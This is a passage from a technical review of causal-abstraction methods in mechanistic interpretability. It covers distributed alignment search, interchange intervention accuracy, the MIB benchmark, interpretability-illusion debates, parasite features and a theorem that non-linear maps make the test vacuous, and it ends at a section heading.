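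The second experiment used BERT, an early transformer from Google, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences in each pair differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the relation. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second, and one for whether the sentences contain a negation. When each variable was assigned 256 of the vector's 768 dimensions, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in layer 9. The best alignment with individual neurons scored 51%. The paper also reports a search over groups of neurons, but prints the same nine scores for this task as for the equality task, probably by mistake.

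Geiger and colleagues then tested what the aligned directions encoded by training a second rotation to look for an input's identity within the directions that DAS had found. In the equality network, this search did no better than chance, so the directions seem to encode the relation itself. In BERT, it reached 98%. The directions that appeared to encode "taxi implies car" encoded the two words, and later layers could compute the relation from them. Both original alignments had a perfect IIA, so IIA did not distinguish a stored relation from the information needed to compute it.

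As a check, the researchers ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which performed at chance. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input, because DAS had more random structure to search. The researchers took the result as evidence that DAS cannot create entirely new behaviour out of random structure. The rise in IIA is also a reason to repeat the check whenever the searched space is large.

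In *Interpretability at Scale*, published later in 2023, Wu, Geiger and colleagues scaled the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. Their version, Boundless DAS, learns how many dimensions to use instead of leaving the choice to the researcher. The task was to determine whether a price lay between two bounds. An algorithm with two yes-or-no variables, one for each bound, matched the model well. The experiment showed that the search was practical in a model that was large at the time, though the task was still simple.

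### The MIB benchmark

Researchers usually tested such methods on different tasks and models, which made the results hard to compare. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark*, by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), provides common tests in two tracks. The tasks include indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B.

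In the circuit localisation track, each method supplies circuits of several sizes. The benchmark replaces everything outside a circuit with values from an altered prompt and measures how much of the network's performance survives:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full network − empty circuit)

One summary score averages faithfulness over the circuit sizes, and higher is better. The other averages the distance between faithfulness and 1, and lower is better. A method whose circuits all had a faithfulness of 1.2 would score 1.2 on the first measure and 0.2 on the second, while one whose circuits all had 0.95 would score 0.95 and 0.05. The first measure therefore favours circuits that do the task well, while the second favours circuits that behave like the network, which means they also include any components that work against the right answer. Attribution methods, such as EAP-IG,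 and methods that learn which edges to keep did best in this track.

In the causal variable localisation track, the benchmark supplies an algorithm and pairs of inputs. Each method must find the features that carry a given variable, such as the carried digit in an addition, and is scored using interchange interventions. DAS did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the activation vector. DAS has an advantage because it is trained to minimise disagreement between the network and the algorithm under the same kind of intervention that the benchmark uses for scoring, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features without using the algorithm. The result shows that DAS is better at finding a variable the researcher has already named, but it does not establish which method is better at suggesting variables.

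### What a high or low score supports

A high IIA on new pairs supports predictions about further swaps of the same kind. If copying the aligned directions produced the algorithm's answer on 98% of a random sample, it will probably do so on other inputs from the same source. Any stronger conclusion requires comparing the score with that of a patch that changes nothing, as the conjunction example shows. Even a perfect score does not establish that every direction in the aligned set matters.

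A low IIA counts against the claim that a neuron alone plays the role of a variable in the algorithm, but the neuron may still contribute to the output. Suppose the adding network has a second neuron, L4, that also holds the subtotal, and the output is *c* plus the average of L3 and L4. Patching L3 alone from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 3, 5) gives 5 + (9 + 4)/2, or 11.5, whereas the algorithm's output would be 14. With digits as inputs, L3 has an IIA of 6.7%, the same as the idle neuron L2, even though L3 supplies half of the subtotal. Patching L3 and L4 together gives 14 and an IIA of 100%.

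The score also depends on how the network combines the copies. If the output is *c* plus the larger of L3 and L4, patching L3 alone works whenever the source's subtotal is at least as large as the base's. L3 and L4 then score 53% each, and the two together again score 100%.

DAS can solve this problem if both copies are in the vector it searches, because one direction can give equal weight to L3 and L4 and move them together. It cannot if the copies are at different tokens or in different layers and the researcher searches one place at a time. Each place would then have a low score, which shows only that the place does not carry the variable by itself in the coordinates tested. The researcher might mistakenly conclude that the network does not use a subtotal.

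The score can also depend on how many dimensions the intervention changes. In one of the equality networks, with 16 neurons per layer, DAS scored 88% when intervening on one dimension and 100% when intervening on eight. A score can also be low because the intervention is made at a point where the network has already combined the variable with others, or because the algorithm describes the network correctly on only some inputs.

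### Separating the inputs that an algorithm fits

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to find those inputs. They first discard inputs that the network gets wrong. They then draw a graph in which each remaining input is a point, and connect two points if swaps in both directions agree with the algorithm. The algorithm fits a set of inputs if nearly all its points are connected, so they search for large sets with at least 98% of the possible connections. They also train a classifier to predict which set a new input belongs to.

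Their first test used GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to compute (*p* AND *q*) OR *r*, where *p*, *q* and *r* are facts about whether certain tokens are equal. They deliberately began with an algorithm whose only variable was the final answer. At one position in layer 7, DAS found an alignment for this variable with an IIA of about 78%. The inputs fell into two sets, according to whether *p* AND *q* was true. When it is false, the answer is *r*, so directions that carry only *r* can be mistaken for directions that carry the whole answer.

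The score of 78% is close to the 81% IIA expected under this explanation. If the directions carry *r* alone, and *p*, *q* and *r* are each true half the time, the network and the algorithm agree whenever *r* is true in the source. When *r* is false there, the network's answer depends on *p* AND *q* in the base, and the algorithm's on *p* AND *q* in the source. These match 62.5% of the time, so averaging the two cases gives 81%.

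Li and colleagues added a variable for *p* AND *q* and repeated the process. The new variable split in the same way into *p* and *q* at an earlier layer. They concluded that the model computes (*p* AND *q*) OR *r* rather than the logically equivalent (*p* OR *r*) AND (*q* OR *r*).

However, high agreement within a set is not always informative. In the set where *p* AND *q* is true, the answer is true whatever the patch does to *r*, so every swap passes. Agreement in the other set is informative because the answer there has to change with *r*.

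A larger test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. Each prompt lists ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asks about one of them. The hypothesis is that the vector at the last token carries the position of the relevant statement. If so, copying this vector from a prompt that asks about the last statement into a base prompt should make the model answer from the base prompt's last statement. Such swaps worked well for statements near the ends of the list and badly for those in the middle, a pattern that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found by hand. Only 24% of prompt pairs gave the predicted answers in both directions. The hypothesis fitted prompts that asked about one of the first three statements or the last one. On new inputs that a classifier assigned to this fitting set, IIA was 90% when the classifier used the statement's position and 98% when it used features from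 a sparse autoencoder. Because the set includes several positions, the hypothesis often predicts that a swap within it will change the answer.

The third test is weaker in this respect. Li and colleagues looked for directions in Llama-3.1-8B that carry the language spoken in a city, using a version of DAS designed to leave other facts about the city alone. IIA on new inputs was only 14.3%, but it was about 98% within a set of mostly English-speaking cities and within a set of mostly Spanish-speaking ones. Two English-speaking cities have the same answer, so a patch that did nothing would also pass. The 98% is therefore little evidence that the directions carry language even for those cities. The researchers concluded that the directions do not represent language in general.

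Discarding the inputs on which an algorithm fails raises IIA. The classifier guards against this because it must identify the inputs that the algorithm fits without access to the results of their swaps. The method needs a task and an initial alignment, and Li and colleagues have mostly tried it on algorithms with one variable.

### Statistical guarantees

An IIA computed from a few thousand pairs is an estimate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides guaranteed error margins for such scores. For the simplest margin, the researcher fixes the number of tests *n* in advance, and the true score lies within √(log(40)/(2*n*)) of the estimate with 95% confidence, where log is the natural logarithm. For 1,000 tests, the margin is 4.3 percentage points.

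Researchers often check results as they come in and stop when the results seem good enough, which invalidates this margin. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often one looks. For each possible true score, the more efficient kind places a series of imaginary bets that would break even on average if that score were right. It rejects the score if the winnings ever reach 20 times the initial stake. The chance of ever rejecting the true score is at most 5%.

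Researchers may also want to concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. Asiaee allows this but weights each result by the swap's probability under the original sampling rule divided by its probability under the new one, so that the weighted average still estimates the original score.

One experiment simplified a handwritten-digit recognition network by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in a hidden layer. Each test swapped the activations of randomly selected kept neurons between two images and compared the original and simplified networks. The table gives the estimated agreement for the best method of choosing which neurons to keep.

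| Chance of swapping each neuron | Agreement | Tests needed to certify at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.0% | 64 |
| 50% | 68.9% | Not certified |

The simplification is the same in both rows, so the score depends heavily on which interventions one samples. At a 10% swap rate, a simpler confidence sequence needed 1,141 tests to reach the conclusion that the betting method reached in 64.

Asiaee also evaluated circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small by denoising their heads. The average recovery was 96.4% for a circuit of three name mover heads and 97.2% for one of 13 heads. The clean values of late heads already include the effects of earlier ones, so the high score for three heads doesn't mean that the other ten are unnecessary. The calculation also caps scores at 100%, so a circuit that overshoots on some prompts would appear to match the network. The guarantee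 covers only the estimate of the chosen score, not whether that score measures the right thing or whether the network uses the proposed algorithm.

### Addition in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used interchange interventions to test which of two algorithms Llama-3.1-8B uses. To find the month six months after August, the model could count around a circle of 12 months, or it could compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. Earlier work had found that language models arrange the months in a circle in activation space, which made the first option plausible.

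The researchers trained DAS separately on questions about months, weekdays and hours, and on ordinary sums. In all four tasks, the results pointed to the MLP in layer 18 at the last token. Just before this MLP, the starting month and the number of months to add each had an IIA above 95%. Just after it, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while directions for the answer emerged. The drop suggests that the MLP has combined the starting month with the number to add, so the month can no longer be swapped separately.

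Feucht and colleagues tested which of the two algorithms the model used by copying the answer directions from a question about months into an ordinary sum. For "six months after August", the copied directions should encode 2 if the model had already converted the total to a position in the year, or 14 if it had only added. The model gave the total that simple addition predicts in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never named a month. Totals of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both correspond to March. In the reverse experiment, copying 14 from a sum into a question about months tended to produce February. Across months, weekdays and hours, such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time at layer 18.

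These swaps between tasks are better evidence than the original IIA scores because DAS had learned each set of directions within one task. Its training never selected for directions that would produce a number from a month question or a month from a sum.

The model represents the total by its position on six circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For example, 4 and 14 are at the same point on the circle with period 10, but opposite each other on the circle with period 20. This would explain the answers that were 100 too high, because numbers that differ by 100, such as 14 and 114, are at the same point on all six circles.

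Feucht and colleagues then looked for neurons in the layer 18 MLP that write to the answer directions for addition. They found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP, and nearly all the neurons that mattered for the other tasks were among them. Setting the 28 to zero reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. The errors with only the 28 active were mostly on sums of two large numbers, so the 28 probably don't include some neurons for the larger circles.

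Another experiment gives weaker support. The researchers changed the total by moving the activation along the circles, but had to multiply the normal radius by 10 to change the model's answers. This may take the network well outside its usual range. They acknowledge that the circles alone may not fully control the later layers. The study covers only one model and questions that count forwards, and the researchers do not explain how the later layers turn 14 into February.

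## Constructed cases in which an irrelevant component passes the test

An idle unit can belong to a group that passes an abstraction test, as A₂ did in network 2. Researchers have also constructed cases in which the idle part passes on its own and the alignment assigns no role to the part that produces the output.

### Two inputs that are always equal

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes a causal model with two inputs, X₁ and X₂. X₃ copies X₁, and the output X₅ copies X₃, so X₂ has no effect on the output. The only inputs that occur are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

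The high-level model is a chain in which Y₂ copies Y₁ and Y₃ copies Y₂. The author lets Y₂ stand for X₃ and Y₃ for X₅, but lets Y₁ stand for X₂, the wrong input. Whether this is a valid abstraction depends on the interventions under which the two models must agree. The post requires them to agree when there is no intervention and when an intervention sets Y₂ and X₃ to the same value. It allows no intervention on the inputs.

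| Input | Intervention | X₂, X₃, X₅ | Y₁, Y₂, Y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | None | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (0, 0) | X₃ and Y₂ set to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | X₃ and Y₂ set to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0) | None | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The first four rows agree, and the two remaining permitted tests only set X₃ to the value it already has. The chain therefore passes, although it wrongly implies that X₂ causes the output. The error appears only in the last row, on an input that never occurs.

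One commenter said that every causal explanation needs assumptions about the inputs, because for any model one can build another that agrees with it on the tested inputs and differs on a new one. The author accepted this but said the complaint was that the chain misdescribes the mechanism even on (0, 0) and (1, 1). Another commenter wanted to allow explanations that hold only on a narrow range of inputs, since networks learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on adversarial ones. Such an explanation should state its condition, which here is *x*₁ = *x*₂. The author answered that the chain predicts correctly under this condition but still isn't a good account of how the model computes its output.

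The puzzle arises only if one does not intervene on the inputs. Constructive abstraction also covers interventions on the variable that Y₁ stands for. Setting X₂ to 1 on the input (0, 0) leaves X₃ and X₅ at 0, but setting Y₁ to 1 makes Y₂ and Y₃ equal to 1, so the chain fails. It passes if Y₁ stands for X₁ instead. Interchange interventions lead to the same conclusion. Over the four pairs of base and source, X₁ has an IIA of 100%, while X₂ has 50%, no better than a patch that does nothing.

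The author claims that the definition from Geiger and colleagues is open to the same objection. This is right only if X₁ and X₂ form a single group, which a footnote in the post permits, because then no permitted intervention separates them. But the alignment then no longer favours X₂, because its value map sends (0, 0) to 0 and (1, 1) to 1, which can be written as either "take *x*₂" or "take *x*₁". The puzzle therefore survives only in the weaker form seen in network 2, where the abstraction is correct about the group but does not show which member matters.

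### A patch through a dormant pathway

Changing X₂ never changes the output, so patching it is enough to reveal the mistake. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a harder case in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, in which patching along a direction changes the output exactly as the algorithm predicts, but through a pathway that they argue the network does not normally use.

The direction is the sum of two others. One is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but no change along it can affect the output. The other is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but has nearly the same value on all ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three hidden neurons:

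*h*₁ = *x*  
*h*₂ = 0  
*h*₃ = *x*  
output = (0 × *h*₁) + (2 × *h*₂) + *h*₃

The network returns *x*. The table shows what happens when the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| Patched direction | *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ (disconnected) | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| *h*₂ (dormant) | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| *h*₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| *h*₁ and *h*₂ in equal parts | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

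In the last row, the base and the source differ by 4 along *h*₁ but not along *h*₂. Patching along the diagonal between *h*₁ and *h*₂ adds 2 to each neuron. The addition to *h*₁ has no effect, but *h*₂ now contributes 2 × 2 = 4, which raises the output from 1 to 5. A researcher who looked only at the output could not tell this patch from the one on *h*₃.

MLP layers have many disconnected directions. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, but its output matrix maps their activations to a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space have no effect on anything later in the network.

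Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in a trained model by returning to the IOI task, where the S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal indicating whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to find one direction for this signal in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after that layer. Both places lie between the two sets of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the MLP.

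The researchers then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. They measured the fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value. At 100% the two names have equal logits, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit. The connected part of a direction is what remains after removing the component that the next matrix maps to zero.

| Patched at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
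|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, but the direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect. A direction in the residual stream was also found without training on the model's answers, by calculating which change would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference by 111.5%, which is independent evidence that the signal is in the residual stream.

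Makelov and colleagues also connect their result with model editing. Patching along one direction has nearly the same effect as a rank-one change to a weight matrix, the kind of edit that ROME makes. An edit may therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. That would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had not located them.

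### Whether such directions are illusions

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" but do not dispute the measurements. Their own DAS runs gave an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Because the model gets 91.6% of the prompts right, they take the 4% to mean that DAS found nothing in the MLP and that there is therefore no false finding to explain.

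They also distrust the logit measure. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the answer stays the same. That example starts from a near tie, however, whereas on IOI the right name initially leads by about 3.5 logits on average, or odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that lead would cut the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with this effect could together change the answer.

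Wu and colleagues also criticize the experiments on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model return the answer from the source prompt. Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions can do this but would fail on other facts. They recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

Wu and colleagues' main argument is that nothing keeps earlier layers from using directions that don't affect later layers, so a genuine representation may lie partly in those directions. They apply the test of Makelov and colleagues to *h*₃, which everyone accepts as a good direction in the small network. The output depends only on 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, so *h*₃ has a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching with the connected part alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead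 of 5. *h*₃ keeps only 20% of its effect and would therefore count as an illusion.

This calculation depends on the length of the connected part, which is about 0.45, whereas patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. After rescaling to length 1, the output is 5 and *h*₃ keeps its whole effect. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale, and say that this would make the supposed illusion larger, but calculating the patched output directly gives the opposite result. The diagonal direction doesn't fail the test either, since it keeps 40% of its effect without rescaling and 100% with it. The network has one output, so all directions that affect it have the same connected part apart from length, and the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones. In GPT-2 small, where the connected part can vary over up to 768 dimensions, the two directions gave very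 different results.

Wu and colleagues make a better argument by describing the network in other coordinates, in which its computation is *x* − *x* + *x*. The diagonal direction supplies the first *x*, a perpendicular direction supplies −*x*, and *h*₃ supplies the last *x*. The rule A₁ + A₂ − A₃ has the same structure, and in that case A₁ and A₂ each pass the test alone. In this description, the diagonal direction is always active, but the perpendicular direction cancels its effect.

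Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are arbitrary in their small network, because a rotation of the hidden layer would exchange the roles of *h*₃ and the diagonal. They think a similar argument is unlikely to show that the MLP direction in GPT-2 is relevant. Their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components contains such a direction, and they find it implausible that all these layers represent the signal twice with exactly opposite effects. A rotation that exchanged the roles in GPT-2 would also have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate components.

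*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares a learned patch with a patch of the whole state at the same site. For the MLP on IOI, the learned patch has an effect of 46.7%, against −8% for the whole layer. When the whole layer takes its values from the other sentence, the dormant part keeps its usual value and the effect disappears. The learned direction is suspect because patching the whole layer produces almost none of the predicted effect. Having a larger effect than the whole state would not be enough evidence, since the good direction in the residual stream does too (140.7% against 123.6%). The comparison does not expose the problem in the small network, where patching the whole hidden layer gives 5, the same as the diagonal patch, because the layer includes *h*₃.

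Checking the size of the patch would not rule out these cases. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that the change along a learned direction is never longer than the difference between the two natural states, so the patch can activate a dormant pathway without making the activations unusually large.

### Parasite features

A researcher can recognise a dormant direction because it hardly varies on ordinary inputs. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes patches that join two directions, both of which the network may use for other purposes. One, the discriminative direction, separates inputs by some feature, such as the gender of a sentence's subject. The other, the steering direction, controls some output, such as whether the next verb is singular or plural. A parasite feature results when an alignment map uses the first direction to move activations along the second,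 even though the two are causally independent in the network.

They begin with a language model that matches verbs to the number of the subject. They add a neuron to one layer that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing weights, so the enlarged model gives the same output as the original on every input. They then propose a false algorithm, which gives masculine subjects a singular verb and feminine subjects a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are".

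A numerical example shows how a patch can make this algorithm appear to work. The model's number coordinate is −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and its gender neuron is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman". Both subjects are singular, so their coordinates (gender, number) are (−3, −1) and (3, −1). A researcher patches from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence along the direction at 45 degrees to both axes. The sentences differ by 6 in gender and 0 in number, and the patch adds half the sum of these differences, 3, to each coordinate, giving (0, 2). The number coordinate has moved from −1 to +2, so the model produces a plural verb.

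If the gender neuron took only the values −1 and +1, the patch would add 1 to each coordinate, and the number coordinate would reach 0, halfway between singular and plural. A rotation cannot amplify the difference, but a general linear map can, because it can measure the difference along one direction and add a multiple of it along another. Multiplying the gender difference of 2 by 1.5 gives 3, which again moves the number coordinate from −1 to +2.

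### When a parasite feature exists

Some of the same researchers had already proved that unrestricted non-linear maps can align any network with any algorithm. The new theorem concerns linear maps. It assumes a steering direction with a threshold *t*: the output is of one kind when the coordinate is above *t* and of the other kind when it is below −*t*. It also assumes a discriminative direction along which one class of inputs lies above *d* and the other below −*d*. The two directions must not be parallel, and the activations must satisfy:

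gap / spread > (max + *t*) / (2*d*)

"Gap" is the smallest distance between any normal activation and a steering threshold, "max" is the largest absolute value of any normal activation along the steering direction, and "spread" is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class. The inequality ensures that there is a multiplier large enough that changing the class pushes the activation past the threshold, but small enough that swapping two inputs of the same class does not.

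For rotations, Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem under stricter conditions. One is that *d* exceeds max + *t*. If *t* is 0.5 in the example above, *d* must exceed 1.5, which is possible with gender values of ±3 but not ±1. The other limits how much inputs of the same class may vary along the two directions.

Pairs with the same gender need separate treatment. The table applies the 45-degree patch to all four kinds of pair, with gender at ±3.

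| Base | Source | Algorithm's verb | Number coordinate after the patch | Model's verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Man | Singular | −1 | Singular |
| Man | Woman | Plural | +2 | Plural |
| Woman | Man | Singular | −4 | Singular |
| Woman | Woman | Plural | −1 | Singular |

The last pair fails because the patch changes nothing, and the model normally gives a singular verb after "woman". With equal numbers of each pair, IIA would be 75%. In their experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained the map so that same-gender patches would leave the odds between the two verb forms unchanged, not so that they would produce the algorithm's verb. Their proof correspondingly assumes that the unpatched output already agrees with the algorithm. It shows that a swap within a class does not change the output, so without this assumption it would not follow that the patched output agrees with the algorithm.

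The gender example shows that success on pairs with different genders is weak evidence. It is not a complete counterexample to causal abstraction, because anyone who ran the unpatched model on "woman" sentences would reject the algorithm. A case in which the algorithm also predicts the unpatched model's outputs would be more worrying.

### Agreement and addition in trained models

Sutter and colleagues first looked for the gender parasite in Pythia 1B without adding a neuron. They trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences, patched the residual stream at the end of the subject, and tested the maps on 50 new pairs. They compared a rotation, as in ordinary DAS, with rotation+linear, which applies a linear map to just two coordinates after the rotation. Rotation+linear had strong effects across layers, larger than those of the rotation alone.

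They scored the maps by the change in log odds. A score of 2 means that the patch makes the intended verb form about seven times as likely relative to the other form. In two further models, the best scores in any layer were:

| Model | Rotation | Rotation+linear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 2.83 |

In GPT-2 medium, ordinary rotations did as well as the richer maps, so a researcher cannot avoid the problem simply by using standard DAS.

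To find out what the maps had learned, the researchers moved activations to points across the plane of the two coordinates and recorded the output at each point. In Pythia, the inputs separated by gender along one diagonal, and the outputs separated into singular and plural along the other. The researchers then trained the same kind of map on genuine agreement between a subject's number and its verb, and the score in the best layer was 4.3. There, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

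The addition experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and a variable from the MIB benchmark that records whether the ones digits carry. They carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29, so patching the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to align this variable, but rotation+linear, trained on 34,400 pairs, succeeded on new sums, most clearly in layer 20. The model answers over 99% of these sums correctly, so the algorithm also fits its unpatched outputs, and the objection about same-gender pairs does not apply.

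The map of outputs again had the shape of a parasite, with inputs separated by carry along one diagonal and changes of +10 and −10 along the other. Sutter and colleagues ran two controls:

- They ablated the two-dimensional plane that the map had found. Accuracy on sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they ablated random planes in ten trials, it averaged 99.12%, with a reported spread of 0.13 points.
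- They trained new maps to make the same carry information change the answer by *n* instead of 10, for every *n* from 1 to 9. All of them succeeded at least 96.6% of the time.

The ablation suggests that the model hardly needs the plane for addition, though the researchers acknowledge that other components might have compensated, as in self-repair. The drop is small, but it puts performance below the random average by about two and a half times the reported spread, so the plane may have some effect.

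The second control is more informative because no one thinks that Llama contains a variable that adds 3 whenever the ones digits carry, yet the method produces one. Its success with a variable that adds 10 is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a carry. The model may still represent a carry, and Sutter and colleagues note that it could do so non-linearly. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model represents a total by its position on several circles, which may not require a separate carry.

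A third task linked the topic of a sentence to its sentiment. In sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", a patch that changed the subject from food to entertainment, or the reverse, multiplied the odds of the target label over the other label by 37 on new examples. Patches between two subjects of the same kind also shifted the log odds, by about 1.5. In this task, the researchers had trained same-kind patches to raise the probability of the label assigned to that kind, rather than to leave the odds unchanged as in the gender task.

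Sutter and colleagues describe the directions from Makelov and colleagues as a special case of parasite features, in which the discriminative direction is disconnected and the steering direction is dormant. The weak point of their broader definition is the phrase "causally independent", which they do not define formally. They suggest two signs of independence, each of which they consider generally sufficient but not necessary. The first is that the features are unrelated in the training data, as gender and verb number are. The second is that moving along one direction does not affect the decision made along the other. The carry affects the tens digit, so only the second sign is available in that case.

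### Which checks detect which cases

The equal-inputs puzzle requires a narrower intervention than the post allows, because setting X₂ alone reveals that it is idle, while swapping both inputs together hides this. For the direction in GPT-2's MLP, patching the whole layer removes the effect, and patching only the direction's connected part removes most of it.

Both kinds of check also work on the inert gender neuron. Copying the gender and number coordinates together from "woman" to "man" gives (3, −1), an ordinary state for a singular subject, and the verb stays singular. Copying just one of the coordinates doesn't change the verb either. In a trained model, removing only the disconnected part may not be enough, because other parts of the network may use the gender direction. One would have to patch the discriminative and steering directions separately.

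A whole-state patch is less useful for testing the carry. Copying the entire state at the last token from 20 + 61 into 27 + 64 should give 81, as the algorithm predicts, but it would do so whether or not the model has a carry variable, because 81 is also the answer to 20 + 61. With 18 + 11 as the source, the copied state would contain the whole sum and probably give 29. The control in which the same map must add 3 or 7 avoids this difficulty and doesn't require knowing how the model adds.

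| Check | X₂ in the puzzle | Direction in the MLP | Inert gender neuron | Carry in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare unpatched outputs with the algorithm | Misses it on permitted inputs | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it |
| Patch only the credited variable or direction | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Patch the whole site | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it | Uninformative |
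| Train the same kind of map to produce an implausible effect | Not applicable | Not reported | The task is itself an example | Casts doubt on it |

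## Proofs and searches in which one network fits many algorithms

Parasite features can arise even with linear maps, which can rearrange activations only in limited ways. The definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map, including nonlinear ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that such maps can align almost any network with any algorithm that solves the same task.

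### What the theorem assumes

The theorem has five assumptions:

- One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all finite texts.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- From every layer, the rest of the network can produce each possible output if it receives suitable activations.
- The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable gets its own neuron, in an order that suits the algorithm, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
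- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if activations are real numbers of unlimited precision. They also ran a small trained network on 1,280,000 inputs, ten times with different random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations. The third assumption can fail because a language model's final matrix may prevent some tokens from ever getting the highest score, but earlier research suggests this is rare. The last assumption limits "any algorithm" to algorithms that give correct answers, since one that gives wrong answers would disagree with the network even without an intervention.

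The theorem covers interventions that use values the network itself produces, such as interchange interventions, so it applies to the kind of test researchers run in practice.

### How the proof works

A small example shows the main step. Suppose a network computes *a* XOR *b*, which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. The proposed algorithm copies *a* to a variable V and returns V XOR *b*. The four inputs produce four different activation vectors in some layer, and the map gives each vector two new coordinates:

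00 → (1, 1)  
01 → (2, 2)  
10 → (3, 3)  
11 → (4, 4)

Either coordinate alone now identifies the whole input. Let the first coordinate stand for V, so that the values 1 and 2 mean V = 0 and the values 3 and 4 mean V = 1. The second coordinate is spare.

Patching V from the input 10 into the input 01 replaces the first coordinate and gives (3, 2), a pair that no input produces. The 3 means that V is 1, and the 2 means that *b* is 1, so the algorithm's answer must be 0. By the third assumption, some activation vector makes the later layers output 0. Vectors close enough to it do the same, so there are infinitely many to choose from, and the map sends (3, 2) to one not yet in use. There are 12 such mixed pairs, and once each has a vector with the right output, every swap passes.

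The same procedure works for another algorithm, which copies *b* to V and returns *a* XOR V. The table shows swaps into the base input 01.

| Source | Coordinates after the swap | Output needed if V is *a* | Output needed if V is *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (1, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | (2, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | (3, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | (4, 2) | 0 | 1 |

The algorithms disagree in the first and last rows, and one can build a map that satisfies either algorithm. The full proof repeats this step in each layer that holds a variable. There are always enough vectors, because inputs and swaps produce only countably many states, while there are uncountably many real-valued vectors.

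The map in this example is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. It uses only the fact that the later layers can output both 0 and 1. A perfect score would therefore be no evidence about how the network computes XOR, because a rival algorithm could get the same score. This is why Sutter and colleagues call causal abstraction vacuous without limits on the map.

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

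### Perfect scores on models that cannot do the task

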